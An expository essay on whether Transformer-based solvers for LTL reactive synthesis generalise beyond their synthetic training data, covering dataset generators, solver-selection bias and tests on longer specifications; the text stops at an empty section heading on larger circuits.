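# Do learned solvers for formal synthesis generalise beyond the specifications they were trained on?

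## Formal synthesis and the neural networks trained to do it

Formal synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from a logical formula that states what the system must do. A synthesis program either returns a design that meets the requirements under all circumstances or shows that no such design exists. Most research concerns reactive synthesis, where the system is a hardware circuit or controller that runs indefinitely and must handle any inputs it receives. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in theory in 1969. Solving it in practice has been much harder, and industry has made little use of synthesis because of the cost.

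Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to predict a design directly from the formula instead of running a synthesis algorithm. The networks learn from synthetic specifications of limited size, so much of their usefulness depends on whether they can also handle specifications that are larger or not synthetic.

### An arbiter in temporal logic

Researchers usually write specifications in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL adds operators about time to propositional logic (and, or, not, implies). A formula is true or false of an infinite run, which is an endless sequence of steps, each with a list of the signals that are on. The formula X a ("next a") is true at a step if a holds at the following step. The formula a U b ("a until b") is true if b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that. F a ("eventually a")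 is shorthand for true U a, and G a ("always a") is shorthand for ¬F¬a.

The usual first example is an arbiter. Two clients share one resource, say a memory bus. Client 1 asks for it by raising the signal r1 and may use it when the arbiter raises g1; r2 and g2 do the same job for client 2. The arbiter must never grant both at once, and it must answer every request eventually:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G (r1 → F g1)
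- G (r2 → F g2)

A tiny circuit satisfies all three. It has a single latch, a component that stores one bit from one step to the next, and the bit flips at every step. When the bit is 0 the circuit grants client 1, and when it is 1 the circuit grants client 2. The two grants therefore never coincide, and each client gets a turn every second step. The request wires are not connected to anything. Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, show this design as the output of one of their networks and note that it is the smallest solution.

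The networks write circuits in AIGER, a text format for circuits made of AND gates, inverters and latches. Every signal has an even number, and the odd number after it stands for its negation. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, in *NeuroSynt* (2024), give the arbiter as a worked example. Here it is with a gloss on each line:

```
aag 3 2 1 2 0   highest variable 3; 2 inputs, 1 latch, 2 outputs, 0 AND gates
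2               input r1
4               input r2
6 7             latch: value now is 6, value at the next step is 7 (not 6)
7               output g1
6               output g2
```

The formula allows an arbiter to issue grants without a request, though this may look like cheating. To rule out such grants, an engineer has to add a clause, and the circuit then needs to keep track of requests.

### Playing against the environment

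The alternating circuit counts as a solution because it satisfies the formula whatever the clients do. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, describe this requirement as a game between Adam, who plays the environment, and Eve, who plays the system. In each round Adam picks the inputs, then Eve picks the outputs. Eve wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the formula. A strategy for Eve is a rule that determines her next output from the play so far. The specification is realizable if she has a strategy that wins however Adam plays. Reactive synthesis means deciding whether such a strategy exists and, if so, producing one. If Eve can win, she can do so with finite memory, so a finite circuit is enough.

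If Eve has no winning strategy, Adam has a counter-strategy, which is a rule for choosing inputs that forces a violation whatever the system does. It can also be written as a circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. Suppose the arbiter must also meet a requirement from one of the competition's benchmark families: whenever client 1 makes a request and client 2 makes one a step later, the arbiter must eventually grant both at once. The enlarged formula is still satisfiable, because alternating grants meet it if the clients never make requests in that order. But Adam can force a violation by raising r1 and then r2 one step later. Eve must then either grant both at once, which breaks the first requirement, or never do so, which breaks the new one, so the specification is unrealizable.

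A specification can also restrict Adam. Schmitt and colleagues reproduce a prioritising arbiter from the competition in which a request from a "master" client blocks the ordinary client's grant at the next step. If the master made a request at every step, the ordinary client would be left waiting forever and Eve would lose. The specification therefore assumes G F ¬rm, where rm is the master's request, which means that the master makes no request at infinitely many steps. The full formula has the form "assumptions imply guarantees". Assumptions restrict the inputs, and guarantees state what the system must then do. If Adam breaks an assumption, Eve wins even if the guarantees fail.

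### Finding a circuit and checking one

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete. This means that some algorithm solves it in time that grows like 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the formula's length and p is a polynomial, and that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth on the worst formulas. When n is 10, 2^n is 1,024, while 2^(2^n) has 309 digits.

The two exponentials appear in the textbook method. A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that processes a run step by step and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. This automaton may have exponentially many states in the length of the formula, and it is nondeterministic, which means it can guess, for instance, that a certain request will be the last. Eve cannot rely on guesses about the future, since Adam decides the future after she has moved. The program therefore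 converts the automaton into a deterministic one, which can add a second exponential increase in size, and then solves a game on the resulting graph. Jacobs and colleagues point out that some algorithms avoid this conversion by working with nondeterministic automata. This helps on many inputs but does not improve the worst case.

Checking a finished circuit is much easier than synthesising one, because the circuit already fixes Eve's moves. The model checker only has to determine whether Adam has a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation. Guessing is harmless when searching for a single bad run, so the model checker can use the nondeterministic automaton. It also doesn't have to hold the whole automaton in memory. Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that the problem lies in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. If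 the circuit is wrong, the model checker returns the bad run as a counterexample. PSPACE is provably smaller than 2-EXPTIME, so the gap between checking and synthesis is proven, whereas the gap between P and NP is widely believed but unproven.

A fast procedure can therefore guess a circuit for a model checker to confirm or reject, and a correct guess avoids the doubly exponential search. When Cosler and colleagues ran their network on competition specifications, producing a checked answer took 8.6 seconds on average, of which model checking took 0.35. Checking can take much longer. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran the classical tool ltlsynt on 433 realizable specifications and then checked its 396 solutions. For 42 of them, the model checker had not finished after ten minutes. Model checking is a PSPACE problem, so it can take exponential time, and some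 circuits are large.

### The competition

Ltlsynt, Strix and BoSy are among the symbolic solvers, classical algorithmic tools whose answers are correct by construction. They compete in SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, which began in 2014 alongside the main academic conference on computer-aided verification. In the LTL track, each tool gets an hour per specification. Organisers run a model checker on the circuits the tools return, and the rules allow no wrong answers. A separate ranking rewards small circuits.

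The competition matters here mostly because nearly everyone in the field uses its library of specifications as a test set. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the specifications come from participants' own research, the published literature, and automatic generation. Many belong to families with an adjustable parameter, such as the number of clients an arbiter serves, and the organisers increase it when the existing members of a family become too easy. The LTL collection grew from 286 specifications in 2018 to 942 in 2021 and nearly 1,600 by 2025. In 2021, the median formula was 896 characters long and the longest was 330,512.

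These problems vary widely in difficulty. *SemML 2.0* (2026), which describes a symbolic solver that uses machine learning to guide its search, compares several tools on the 2025 collection. All of them solved the same 924 of the 1,585 specifications in under ten seconds, and 128 remained unsolved by any tool after half an hour. A percentage on SYNTCOMP therefore averages over a majority of problems that are easy for classical tools and a small group that those tools could not solve in that time. Strix won the LTL tracks every year from its first appearance until it stopped taking part in 2023, and ltlsynt won in 2025. The programme of the field's workshop, SYNT (2026), opens with the 2026 contest results.

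### From traces to circuits

The neural work started with an easier, related task. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to produce a single infinite run, or trace, that satisfies a given formula. This problem has no Adam, so the solver picks the inputs as well as the outputs. For the arbiter, a trace with no requests and no grants would be a correct answer, whereas a circuit has to handle every input sequence. Finding a trace is still a PSPACE problem, and checking one is easier than finding it.

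An infinite run needs a finite description, so the network writes it as a "lasso", a finite opening followed by a finite loop that repeats forever. For example, one solution to the formula (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b) has a true and b false at the first step, b true at the second, and any values from then on. In the network's notation, which puts operators before their arguments, the formula is `&UabUa!b` and the trace is `&a!b;b;{1}`.

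For both tasks the solver is a Transformer, the neural architecture behind today's language models, used much as it would be for translation. The input is the formula as a sequence of tokens, one for each signal name and operator. Schmitt and colleagues leave out the parentheses and instead tag each token with its position in the formula's syntax tree, written as a list of left and right turns from the root. Their network processes each assumption and guarantee separately before combining them, which raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over a standard Transformer. The solver outputs the AIGER text one number at a time. It puts one extra token before the circuit to give the verdict, realizable or unrealizable. If the verdict is unrealizable, the circuit is Adam's counter-strategy.

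At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the formula and the tokens written so far. It does not build an automaton or solve a game. The simplest way to use it is to take the most probable token every time. Beam search instead keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step and ends with k complete candidates. The model checker tests all k, and the problem counts as solved if any one is correct. The networks are small by current standards (the one in *NeuroSynt* has about 15 million parameters) and are trained only on formulas assembled by a generator, each paired with one solution from a classical tool.

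### What the networks score on familiar ground

A realizable specification has infinitely many correct circuits, but the dataset contains only one of them, so accuracy is measured in two ways. Syntactic accuracy is the share of specifications for which the network's answer is identical to the one in the dataset. Semantic accuracy is the share for which the answer is correct, whether or not it is identical. For example, if the dataset's arbiter starts with client 1, a correct arbiter that starts with client 2 counts towards semantic accuracy but not syntactic accuracy.

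The baselines below are for held-out specifications, which the network did not see in training but which came out of the same generator.

| Network and task | Semantic accuracy | Syntactic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues, traces, beam size 3 | 96.8% | 69.1% |
| Schmitt and colleagues, circuits, beam size 1 | 53.1% | 31.0% |
| Schmitt and colleagues, circuits, beam size 16 | 78.7% | 45.8% |
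| Cosler and colleagues, circuits | 84.2% | 38.6% |

Results are much better for traces than for circuits, as one would expect. The increase from 78.7% to 84.2% is harder to interpret because Cosler and colleagues changed both the model and the test specifications, which have up to 15 inputs and 15 outputs instead of five of each.

All three groups take the gap between the two columns as a sign that the networks learned the meaning of the logic and not the habits of Strix, the tool that made the training data. A network that had only learned to imitate Strix would presumably be wrong nearly every time its answer differed from Strix's, but these networks often give different answers that are still correct. The inference seems fair, but part of the gap doesn't require a deep grasp of temporal logic. For example, swapping the last two lines of the arbiter circuit changes the text but gives an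 equally good arbiter. The gap was also measured on specifications much like the training examples, so by itself it is weak evidence about how the networks perform on less similar ones.

The results also depend on beam size. The same trained network goes from 53.1% to 78.7% when it generates sixteen candidate circuits instead of one and a model checker identifies the correct ones. On average, 4.6 of the sixteen satisfy the specification. The higher figure therefore measures the network and the checker together.

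Schmitt and colleagues also found that with a single attempt their network gave the right verdict on realizability for 91.4% of specifications, far more often than it gave a correct circuit. Predicting who wins the game is evidently easier than producing a winning strategy. But a verdict alone is of little use in a guess-and-check scheme, because confirming it without a circuit is about as hard as solving the original problem. At beam size 16 the network did better on unrealizable specifications (86.7%) than on realizable ones (70.7%), so the environment's strategies seem to have been easier to write down than the system's, at least in this dataset.

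### Four things "generalise" can mean

The table measures generalisation in the weakest sense. The test specifications are new, but they come from the same generator and have the same size limits as the training specifications. Machine-learning researchers call such test data in-distribution.

People who ask whether a learned solver generalises usually want more than this. They may be asking about size, meaning whether a network can handle formulas that are longer, or that combine more requirements, than any in its training set. They may be asking about difficulty, which differs from size because a classical solver can fail on a short formula and easily solve a long one. The test for difficulty uses formulas of ordinary length on which the classical tool ran out of time. Or they may be asking about source, meaning whether the network can handle specifications that a different generator produced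 or that an engineer wrote for their own purposes. Cosler and colleagues test their network in all four ways and reserve the term "out of distribution" for specifications that their own generator did not produce.

A solver that generalises in one sense may not generalise in another. A network could plausibly handle a formula twice the usual length made of familiar patterns, but fail on a short one from an unfamiliar source. Real specifications also tend to differ from the training data in several ways at once, so a single score on them is hard to explain.

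These networks have already been superseded as solvers. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose reasoning model, solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025 at the first attempt, while ltlsynt solved 1,297. The small networks still provide the cleanest experiments available, because their training data are known. The papers describe the generators in detail and the datasets are public, so anyone can check whether a network was trained on formulas of the same length or kind as a given test formula. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-5.5, and its training data may have included the SYNTCOMP library, which has been on the public web for years.

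## How the training data are made and what bounds them

A Transformer needs hundreds of thousands of examples, but Schmitt and colleagues could collect only 346 specifications from the 2020 competition, and their attempt to train a network on these alone failed. Krsmanovic, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* that industry cannot supply the missing examples because hardware firms keep their designs confidential. They add that formulas assembled purely at random often describe no interesting behaviour. Schmitt and colleagues therefore built a generator that recombines pieces of real specifications.

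### Mining patterns

Schmitt and colleagues split the competition specifications into their assumptions and guarantees and dropped every formula with more than five inputs, more than five outputs or a syntax tree of more than 25 nodes. (The tree has one node for each operator and each occurrence of a signal, so G (r1 → F g1) has five.) This left 157 assumption patterns and 1,942 guarantee patterns. They then replaced the signal names with names chosen at random from five inputs, i0 to i4, and five outputs, o0 to o4, so each pattern keeps its logical structure but is no longer tied to a particular device. For example, G F i0 is an assumption pattern, and G (¬o2 ∨ ¬o4), which forbids o2 and o4 from being true at the same time, is a guarantee pattern.

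### The alternating generator

To build a specification, the generator adds random guarantees until the whole becomes unrealizable, then adds random assumptions until it is realizable again, and repeats. Strix gives the verdict each time. Here is a possible run that ends up close to the prioritising arbiter from the previous section, with rm and gm as the master's request and grant, and r and g as the ordinary client's:

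1. The generator draws G ¬(gm ∧ g). This is realizable, since a circuit can simply never grant anything.
2. It draws G (r → F g). This is still realizable, because the circuit can grant the ordinary client at every step.
3. It draws G (rm → X (¬g ∨ gm)). Together with the first guarantee, this forbids g at the step after any master request. Adam now wins by keeping both requests on forever, so the specification is unrealizable.
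4. The generator switches to assumptions and draws G F r. This doesn't help, because Adam's strategy already satisfies it. The next draw is G F ¬rm, and the specification is realizable again. One latch is enough: it stores the master's last request, and the circuit grants the ordinary client whenever the stored bit is 0.
5. The generator returns to guarantees and draws G (r → g), which demands an immediate grant. Adam wins by raising rm and then r one step later. Five attempts to find a suitable assumption fail, and the run ends.

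The run can contribute two examples: the final, unrealizable specification, paired with Adam's counter-strategy, and the realizable version from just before the last guarantee was added, paired with a circuit for the system. The generator discards the earlier versions. Schmitt and colleagues produced 250,000 examples this way, half of them unrealizable, and used 200,000 for training.

As a result, deleting the last guarantee from an unrealizable example makes it realizable. A person's faulty specification might contain several separate conflicts, and the training data would include few examples like that.

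### The limits and what they exclude

Cosler and colleagues kept this procedure for their 2024 network but relaxed several of the limits.

| | 2021 dataset | 2024 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Competition specifications mined | 346 | 1,075 |
| Assumption patterns kept | 157 | 519 |
| Guarantee patterns kept | 1,942 | 6,841 |
| Inputs and outputs | 5 of each | 15 of each |
| Syntax tree of one pattern | 25 nodes | 30 nodes |
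| Guarantees per specification | 10 | 10 |
| Assumptions per specification | 3 | 3 |
| Attempts to find an assumption | 5 | 7 |
| Solver time | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Highest variable number in the circuit | 50 | 60 |
| Share of circuits with the same number of AND gates | 20% | 20% |
| Training examples | 200,000 | 600,000 |

The 2021 dataset's limit on signals excludes an arbiter for six clients, which needs six request wires. The limit on tree size restricts what a single requirement can express. For example, one of the mined patterns says that whenever i0 occurs, o3 or i3 must follow within three steps. LTL has no operator for "within three steps", so the formula nests "next" operators and takes 17 nodes. Each further step adds five nodes, so a four-step deadline fits under the 2021 limit, a five-step deadline fits only under the 2024 limit, and a six-step deadline fits under neither.

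The limits also interact. If an engineer writes out mutual exclusion pair by pair, an arbiter for four clients needs six exclusion guarantees and four response guarantees, which exactly reaches the limit of ten. Five clients need fifteen. Cosler and colleagues tripled the number of signals but did not change the limit on guarantees, so an arbiter written in this style can still serve at most four clients.

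The variable number of a circuit counts inputs, latches and AND gates together, so with five inputs the 2021 limit leaves room for 45 latches and gates. The circuits use very little memory. Cosler and colleagues report an average of 1.16 latches per circuit in the older dataset and 1.23 in theirs, while a controller that has to count to ten needs four. Nobody set this as a limit, but it may matter as much as the limits that were set. The cap on circuits with equal numbers of AND gates helps prevent trivial circuits, such as the alternating arbiter, which has no gates, from filling much of the dataset, as they otherwise could.

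Once there were up to thirty signals to choose from, randomly filled patterns would seldom share any, and guarantees with no signals in common don't constrain each other. Cosler and colleagues therefore made the generator favour signals already in the specification, with a weight of four. They also made a second version of the new data by merging several patterns into one property of up to 30 nodes. The merged specifications have 3 guarantees on average instead of 5.6, and the average guarantee has 22.9 nodes instead of 12.3. Multiplying these averages gives about 69 nodes of guarantees per specification in both versions. Merging thus gives the network practice with longer formulas, but there is little reason to think that it makes the underlying problems harder. The final 600,000 examples combine the merged data, the unmerged data and a set made under the old limits.

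Small choices in a dataset can also let a network take a shortcut. Krsmanovic and colleagues used the same formula generator and Strix to make 295,665 pairs for a network that matches circuits to specifications. They gave every circuit the same number of wires, whether or not it used them all, because the network could otherwise have found matches by counting wires.

### Textbook patterns and random formulas

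Hahn and colleagues built two kinds of dataset for the easier task of finding a trace, and later tested networks trained on one kind on the other. The first kind starts from 55 patterns in a 1998 catalogue of properties that engineers commonly specify. For example, (F p0) → (p1 U p0) means that if p0 ever happens, p1 must hold until then. The generator fills randomly chosen patterns with signals from a set of six and joins them with "and". It stops when the formula exceeds 126 nodes (41% of runs), when it would need more than eight patterns (21%), when the classical tool Spot takes more than one second to find a trace (37%), or when the formula would become unsatisfiable (1%). Twenty processors produced about 1.66 million formula-trace pairs in a day.

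The second kind uses no patterns. The tool randltl assembles formulas from five signals, giving equal weight to "not", "and", "next" and "until". Hahn and colleagues made a million of these formulas, with at most 35 nodes each and sizes spread almost evenly. They also made a version whose sizes and vocabulary match those of the pattern dataset.

The two kinds look different even at equal size. A typical short random formula is X ¬((¬c ∧ d) U X d), which no engineer is likely to write. "Always" and "eventually" appear throughout the textbook patterns, but the random generator has no operator for either. It can produce "eventually a" only as true U a, which requires the constant "true" on the left of the U, and constants are 2.5 times less likely than signals. A network trained on random formulas should therefore have seen few of the idioms that dominate real specifications.

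### Selection by the solver

All these datasets leave out specifications that the classical tool supplying the solutions can't settle within a time limit, which is 120 seconds for Strix. Such limits probably exclude many specifications, since Spot timed out in more than a third of Hahn and colleagues' runs.

Timeouts presumably exclude a larger share of long specifications than of short ones, so the long ones left in the data are likely to be unusually easy for their length. A network could learn methods that work on those and fail on most other long specifications. Held-out test data would not reveal this failure, because they also exclude specifications that time out.

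A specification that is hard for Strix may not be hard for a different tool or on a faster machine. Both circuit networks, though trained only on specifications that Strix could solve, also solve some on which it timed out. The same happened in symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula for an integral. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network on random functions that the algebra program SymPy could integrate, and the network then integrated some functions that SymPy could not. The filter therefore limits what a network can solve only indirectly, through the training data.

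### Starting from the solution

One way to avoid the filter is to choose the solution first and derive a problem from it. This works well for integration because differentiating is easy. Lample and Charton generated a random function, computed its derivative, and stored the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. This "backward" method needs no solver, so it doesn't exclude functions that are hard to integrate. SymPy solved only 30% of the resulting test problems.

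The method has its own bias towards long problems with short answers, because differentiating a random function usually makes it longer. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their answers 21. "Forward" problems, which start from the function to be integrated, average 19 tokens and their answers 50. Networks trained on one kind did badly on the other. The figures below are for beam size 50.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test |
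|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and integration by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

According to Lample and Charton, the backward network had learned that integrating makes an expression shorter. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x), whose integral is much longer than the function. The third method in the table uses integration by parts to derive new integrals from ones in the dataset. This helped, but only adding forward examples nearly closed the gap. Even the scores above 99% may overstate the networks' ability. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) criticises these methods for producing training and test expressions that are far too similar.

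A solution can also remain visible in the problem. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of a polynomial built from its roots. If the generator leaves it as (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), a network only has to read off the roots, but multiplying it out hides them. They trained networks to find Lyapunov functions, which prove that a physical system is stable in roughly the way that steadily falling energy would. No general method exists for finding these functions, so they had to start from solutions and build problems to match. The simplest construction would have reduced the task to an easier integration problem, so they added random terms to prevent that. Their networks scored 99% on held-out problems generated this way and 73% on out-of-distribution test sets. Adding just 300 easier examples labelled by a classical solver to the training data raised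 the out-of-distribution score to 84%.

Similarly, for synthesis, a program could generate a random circuit and use a model checker to find patterns that the circuit satisfies. Such a dataset could include specifications that Strix can't solve. But the formulas would describe the behaviour of random circuits, which is probably not what engineers ask for. Schmitt, Cosler, Hahn and their colleagues all generated the specification first.

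### Whether any fast generator can cover the hard problems

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, argue that some bias of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem covers NP-hard yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the same for every "no". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the generator is efficient, meaning that it produces each problem with its correct label in polynomial time.

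A polynomial-time generator makes at most polynomially many random choices, or coin flips. Suppose it outputs a problem labelled "yes". Anyone who has the list of coin flips can rerun the generator and get the same problem with the same label, so the list is a short proof that the answer is "yes". The same works for "no", so the task of classifying the generator's output lies in both NP and coNP. If that task were still NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal. Assuming they are not, the generator covers only an easier subproblem and can never produce some instances of the original problem. The same limit applies to a generator that starts with a few solver-labelled examples and multiplies them by quick rewrites.

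The authors also tested this on an NP-complete database problem, deciding whether the results of one query are always contained in the results of another. They labelled a seed set with a theorem prover, then expanded each example into a hundred using rewrites that preserve the label. A network trained on these examples reached 94.2% accuracy on fresh data from the same procedure. Its accuracy fell on the complete set of 537 million small query pairs, even though always answering "no" would have scored above 90% there. It fell further on a balanced set of large queries labelled directly by the prover.

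LTL synthesis fits the theorem in two respects, since it is NP-hard and whether a specification is realizable is a yes-or-no question. But Strix is not a polynomial-time program, and with unlimited time it could label any specification, so the theorem would not apply to its data. Yehuda and colleagues treat such solvers as accurate but too slow to label large training sets.

The time limit changes the answer, and it makes a simpler argument available. Suppose the limit grows polynomially with the length of the formula. Then anyone who wants to classify a specification from the dataset can just run Strix on it. Strix will finish in time, because otherwise the specification would not be there. The specifications in the dataset are thus solvable in polynomial time, while LTL synthesis in general provably is not. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem's and does not depend on NP and coNP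 being different. (The merged specifications need a small extra step, since their labels come from the unmerged versions.)

I think the conclusion is correct but less informative than it seems. It concerns what happens as formulas grow without bound, but the datasets have fixed size limits. Only finitely many specifications fit within those limits, and complexity theory doesn't apply to a finite set, so the specifications missing from the datasets could be 1% of the total or most of it. Yehuda and colleagues also say that their result is about obtaining data, not about what a network can learn from it.

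Their warning about test sets applies only partly to synthesis. A database network outputs "yes" or "no", so grading it requires knowing the right answer. A synthesis network outputs a circuit, which a model checker can check against the specification even if no classical tool has ever solved it. Researchers can therefore test a synthesis network on problems that could not have been in its training set.

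Learned solvers may handle problems that are rare in their training data better than problems that are absent from it. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained networks to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. For 8×8 matrices, one network trained on a broad distribution in which 0.4% of matrices had all their eigenvalues positive. It scored at least 97% on three test sets made up entirely of such matrices. Networks that had never seen a negative eigenvalue scored at most 1% on the test sets that mixed positive and negative ones. Computing eigenvalues is far easier than synthesis, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, the scarcity of circuits with several latches should harm generalisation less than the limits that exclude a kind of specification altogether.

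## Tests on larger and longer specifications

A specification can grow in at least five ways. Its formula can get longer, it can contain more properties (assumptions and guarantees), its largest property can get larger, it can use more signals, and it can require a larger circuit. These quantities often don't grow together. For example, the specification of an arbiter that must eventually answer every request from 100 clients, but may serve several at once, has 100 guarantees and 200 signals. Yet a circuit that gives every client a grant at every step satisfies it with no gates or latches. The formula G (r ↔ X X X X X g), on the other hand, has only two signals and nine nodes, but it requires g to repeat r exactly five steps later. The circuit therefore has to store the last five values of r, which takes five latches, while circuits in the training data average little more than one.

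Most tests of size have made the formula longer or added properties. None of them isolates the effect of the number of signals, and the evidence on circuit size is limited.

### Longer formulas

The simplest test is on the easier task of finding a trace. Hahn and colleagues trained a network on random LTL formulas of at most 35 nodes and tested it on formulas of up to 50 nodes, generated with the same tool. They did the same for propositional logic, which has no time operators, so a solution is just a list of truth values. Cosler and colleagues later ran a comparable test on circuits, using a set of specifications they call "large". The table gives semantic accuracy, with syntactic accuracy in brackets.

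| Task | Limit in training | Larger test set | Familiar sizes | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces for LTL formulas | 35 nodes | up to 50 nodes | 98.5% (83.8%) | 92.2% (67.6%) |
| Truth values for propositional formulas | 35 nodes | 35 to 50 nodes | 96.5% (58.1%) | 86.1% (35.8%) |
| Circuits | 12 properties, 30 nodes each | 14.5 properties on average | 84.2% (38.6%) | 57.7% (10.2%) |

It is unclear whether the 92.2% covers the whole test set or only formulas longer than 35 nodes. If the set also includes the sizes seen in training, with about equal numbers of each size, then those sizes make up 70% of it, and the network would have scored only about 78% on the new ones. Either way, its accuracy fell somewhat but did not collapse. The test is also fairly mild, since 50 nodes is less than one and a half times the training limit. Hahn and colleagues tested another network on formulas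 of up to 254 nodes, but they chose formulas on which the classical tool had timed out, so that test does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### How the network knows where a token is

A Transformer can't distinguish a U b from b U a unless each token carries a code for its position. The standard code depends on the token's place in the sequence. Hahn and colleagues instead used tree positional encoding, the syntax-tree tags mentioned in the first section. This code records the path from the root to the token. Each step to a left child adds the pair 10 and each step to a right child adds 01, with each new pair placed in front of the earlier ones.

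Here are both codes for the response property G (r → F g), counting an only child as a left child:

| Token | Place in the sequence | Path from the root | Tree code |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | (root) | (empty) |
| → | 2 | left | 10 |
| r | 3 | left, left | 10 10 |
| F | 4 | left, right | 01 10 |
| g | 5 | left, right, left | 10 01 10 |

Now suppose the same property comes second in a conjunction, after a property of 35 nodes. The "and" is in place 1 and the first property fills places 2 to 36, so the five tokens move to places 37 to 41. A network trained on at most 35 nodes has had no training examples with tokens in these places. The tree codes change much less: each token's code gets one more pair at the end, because the property is now a right child, and g becomes 10 01 10 01. The beginning of the code, which gives the token's role within its own property, stays the same.

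Hahn and colleagues compared the two positional encodings on the propositional formulas of 35 to 50 nodes. The network scored 86.1% with tree encodings and 75.7% with standard ones, though the two worked equally well on familiar sizes. Tree encodings thus roughly halved the drop in accuracy on larger formulas. Hahn and colleagues also say in their introduction that Transformers with the standard encoding do not generalise to longer formulas. That seems too strong for the propositional case, where such a network still solved three quarters of the larger formulas.

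Tree codes probably help more with wide formulas than with deep ones. Joining many properties with "and" adds only a few steps to each path if the tree is balanced, but a chain of "next" operators adds a step for every operator. A delay longer than any in the training data therefore produces paths absent from that data, even in a short formula.

### A short formula that defeated every network

Hahn and colleagues also wrote some formulas by hand, and found that the hardest had several "until" requirements covering overlapping stretches of time. Most of their networks could solve (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b), which has eight nodes. All of them failed on a version with four "untils":

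(a U (b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ c)) ∧ (a U (b ∧ ¬c)) ∧ (a U (¬b ∧ ¬c))

The right-hand sides are the four possible combinations of *b* and *c*. Only one combination can hold at a time, so a correct trace needs a separate step for each. These steps can come in any order, but *a* must hold at every step before the last of them. One network instead gave a trace with *b* and *c* both true at the first step, both false at the second and both true again at the third. It put no constraints on later steps, so the two combinations in which only one of *b* and *c* is true never have to occur.

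This formula has 27 nodes, and the network had trained on formulas of up to 35, so length can't explain the failure. Each "until" is easy by itself, but all four compete for the same steps, so the network has to fit them into one schedule. If they used separate signals, the solver could satisfy them all at the first step. Hahn and colleagues were not surprised, because overlapping "untils" make LTL satisfiability PSPACE-hard. One handwritten formula can't show how often this happens, but a plot of accuracy against formula length could easily miss such failures if the random generator rarely produces formulas of this kind.

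### More properties, larger properties

The "large" set of Cosler and colleagues comes from the same generator as the training data but has higher limits. Every specification has at least ten properties, with an average of 14.5, against 5.3 in training. The largest property in each specification averages 37.9 nodes, against 22.2. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 57.7%. Cosler and colleagues then pooled this set with the ordinary test set and plotted accuracy against both the number of properties and the size of the largest one. Accuracy declines as specifications grow, but does not clearly drop at 12 properties or 30 nodes, the limits of the training data. The groups with the largest specifications contain few examples, so the plot might not reveal a drop there.

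Most of the fall from 84.2% to 57.7% is about what one would expect if the network handled each property equally well and simply had more chances to make an error. Suppose each property carries the same independent risk of an error. To get 84.2% of specifications right with an average of 5.3 properties, the network must handle each property correctly about 96.8% of the time. At that rate, it would get about 62% right with an average of 14.5 properties, slightly more than the actual 57.7%. This estimate is crude because it relies on averages, and it does not account for the larger size of the individual properties in the "large" set.

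The design of the network may help to explain this. In each layer of an ordinary Transformer, every token can draw information from every other token. Schmitt and colleagues adopted a hierarchical Transformer for synthesis, and Cosler and colleagues kept it. In the first four layers of the half that processes the specification, a token can draw only on other tokens in the same property, meaning a single assumption or guarantee. The next four layers connect the whole specification. The early layers therefore process the fifteenth property exactly as they process the first, and only the later layers have to handle more tokens at once than in training. This design raised accuracy by about ten points, but Schmitt and colleagues measured that gain on specifications of familiar size. How much it contributes on larger ones is unknown.

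The specifications in the "large" set are probably easy for their length, like the long ones in the training data. Cosler and colleagues report syntactic accuracy on this set, which requires a reference circuit for each specification, so the classical tool must have solved them all.

The other feature shows up in an example that Cosler and colleagues print to illustrate what the network can do. It has 30 properties, 14 inputs and 14 outputs, and some of the guarantees fill several lines. Two of its three assumptions are:

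- X G (¬o1 ∨ ((¬i13 ∧ ¬i10) U (¬i13 ∧ i10)))
- X G (¬o13 ∨ ((¬i10 ∧ ¬i11) U (¬i10 ∧ i11)))

If the circuit keeps o1 and o13 on forever, the first assumption requires i10 to come on at some point after the first step, while the second requires it to stay off at every step after the first. The environment can't satisfy both, so an assumption fails and the circuit meets the specification whatever the 27 guarantees are. A circuit with no latches or gates is therefore a correct answer, though the network may have found a different one.

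The same trick works on the 12-property training example that Cosler and colleagues print, which has a similar pair of assumptions. A network could have learned from such examples to look for clashing assumptions, and that skill would apply to specifications of any length. Two examples are too few to judge the whole dataset, so it would be useful to know how many of the "large" specifications have equally small solutions.

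### Larger circuits

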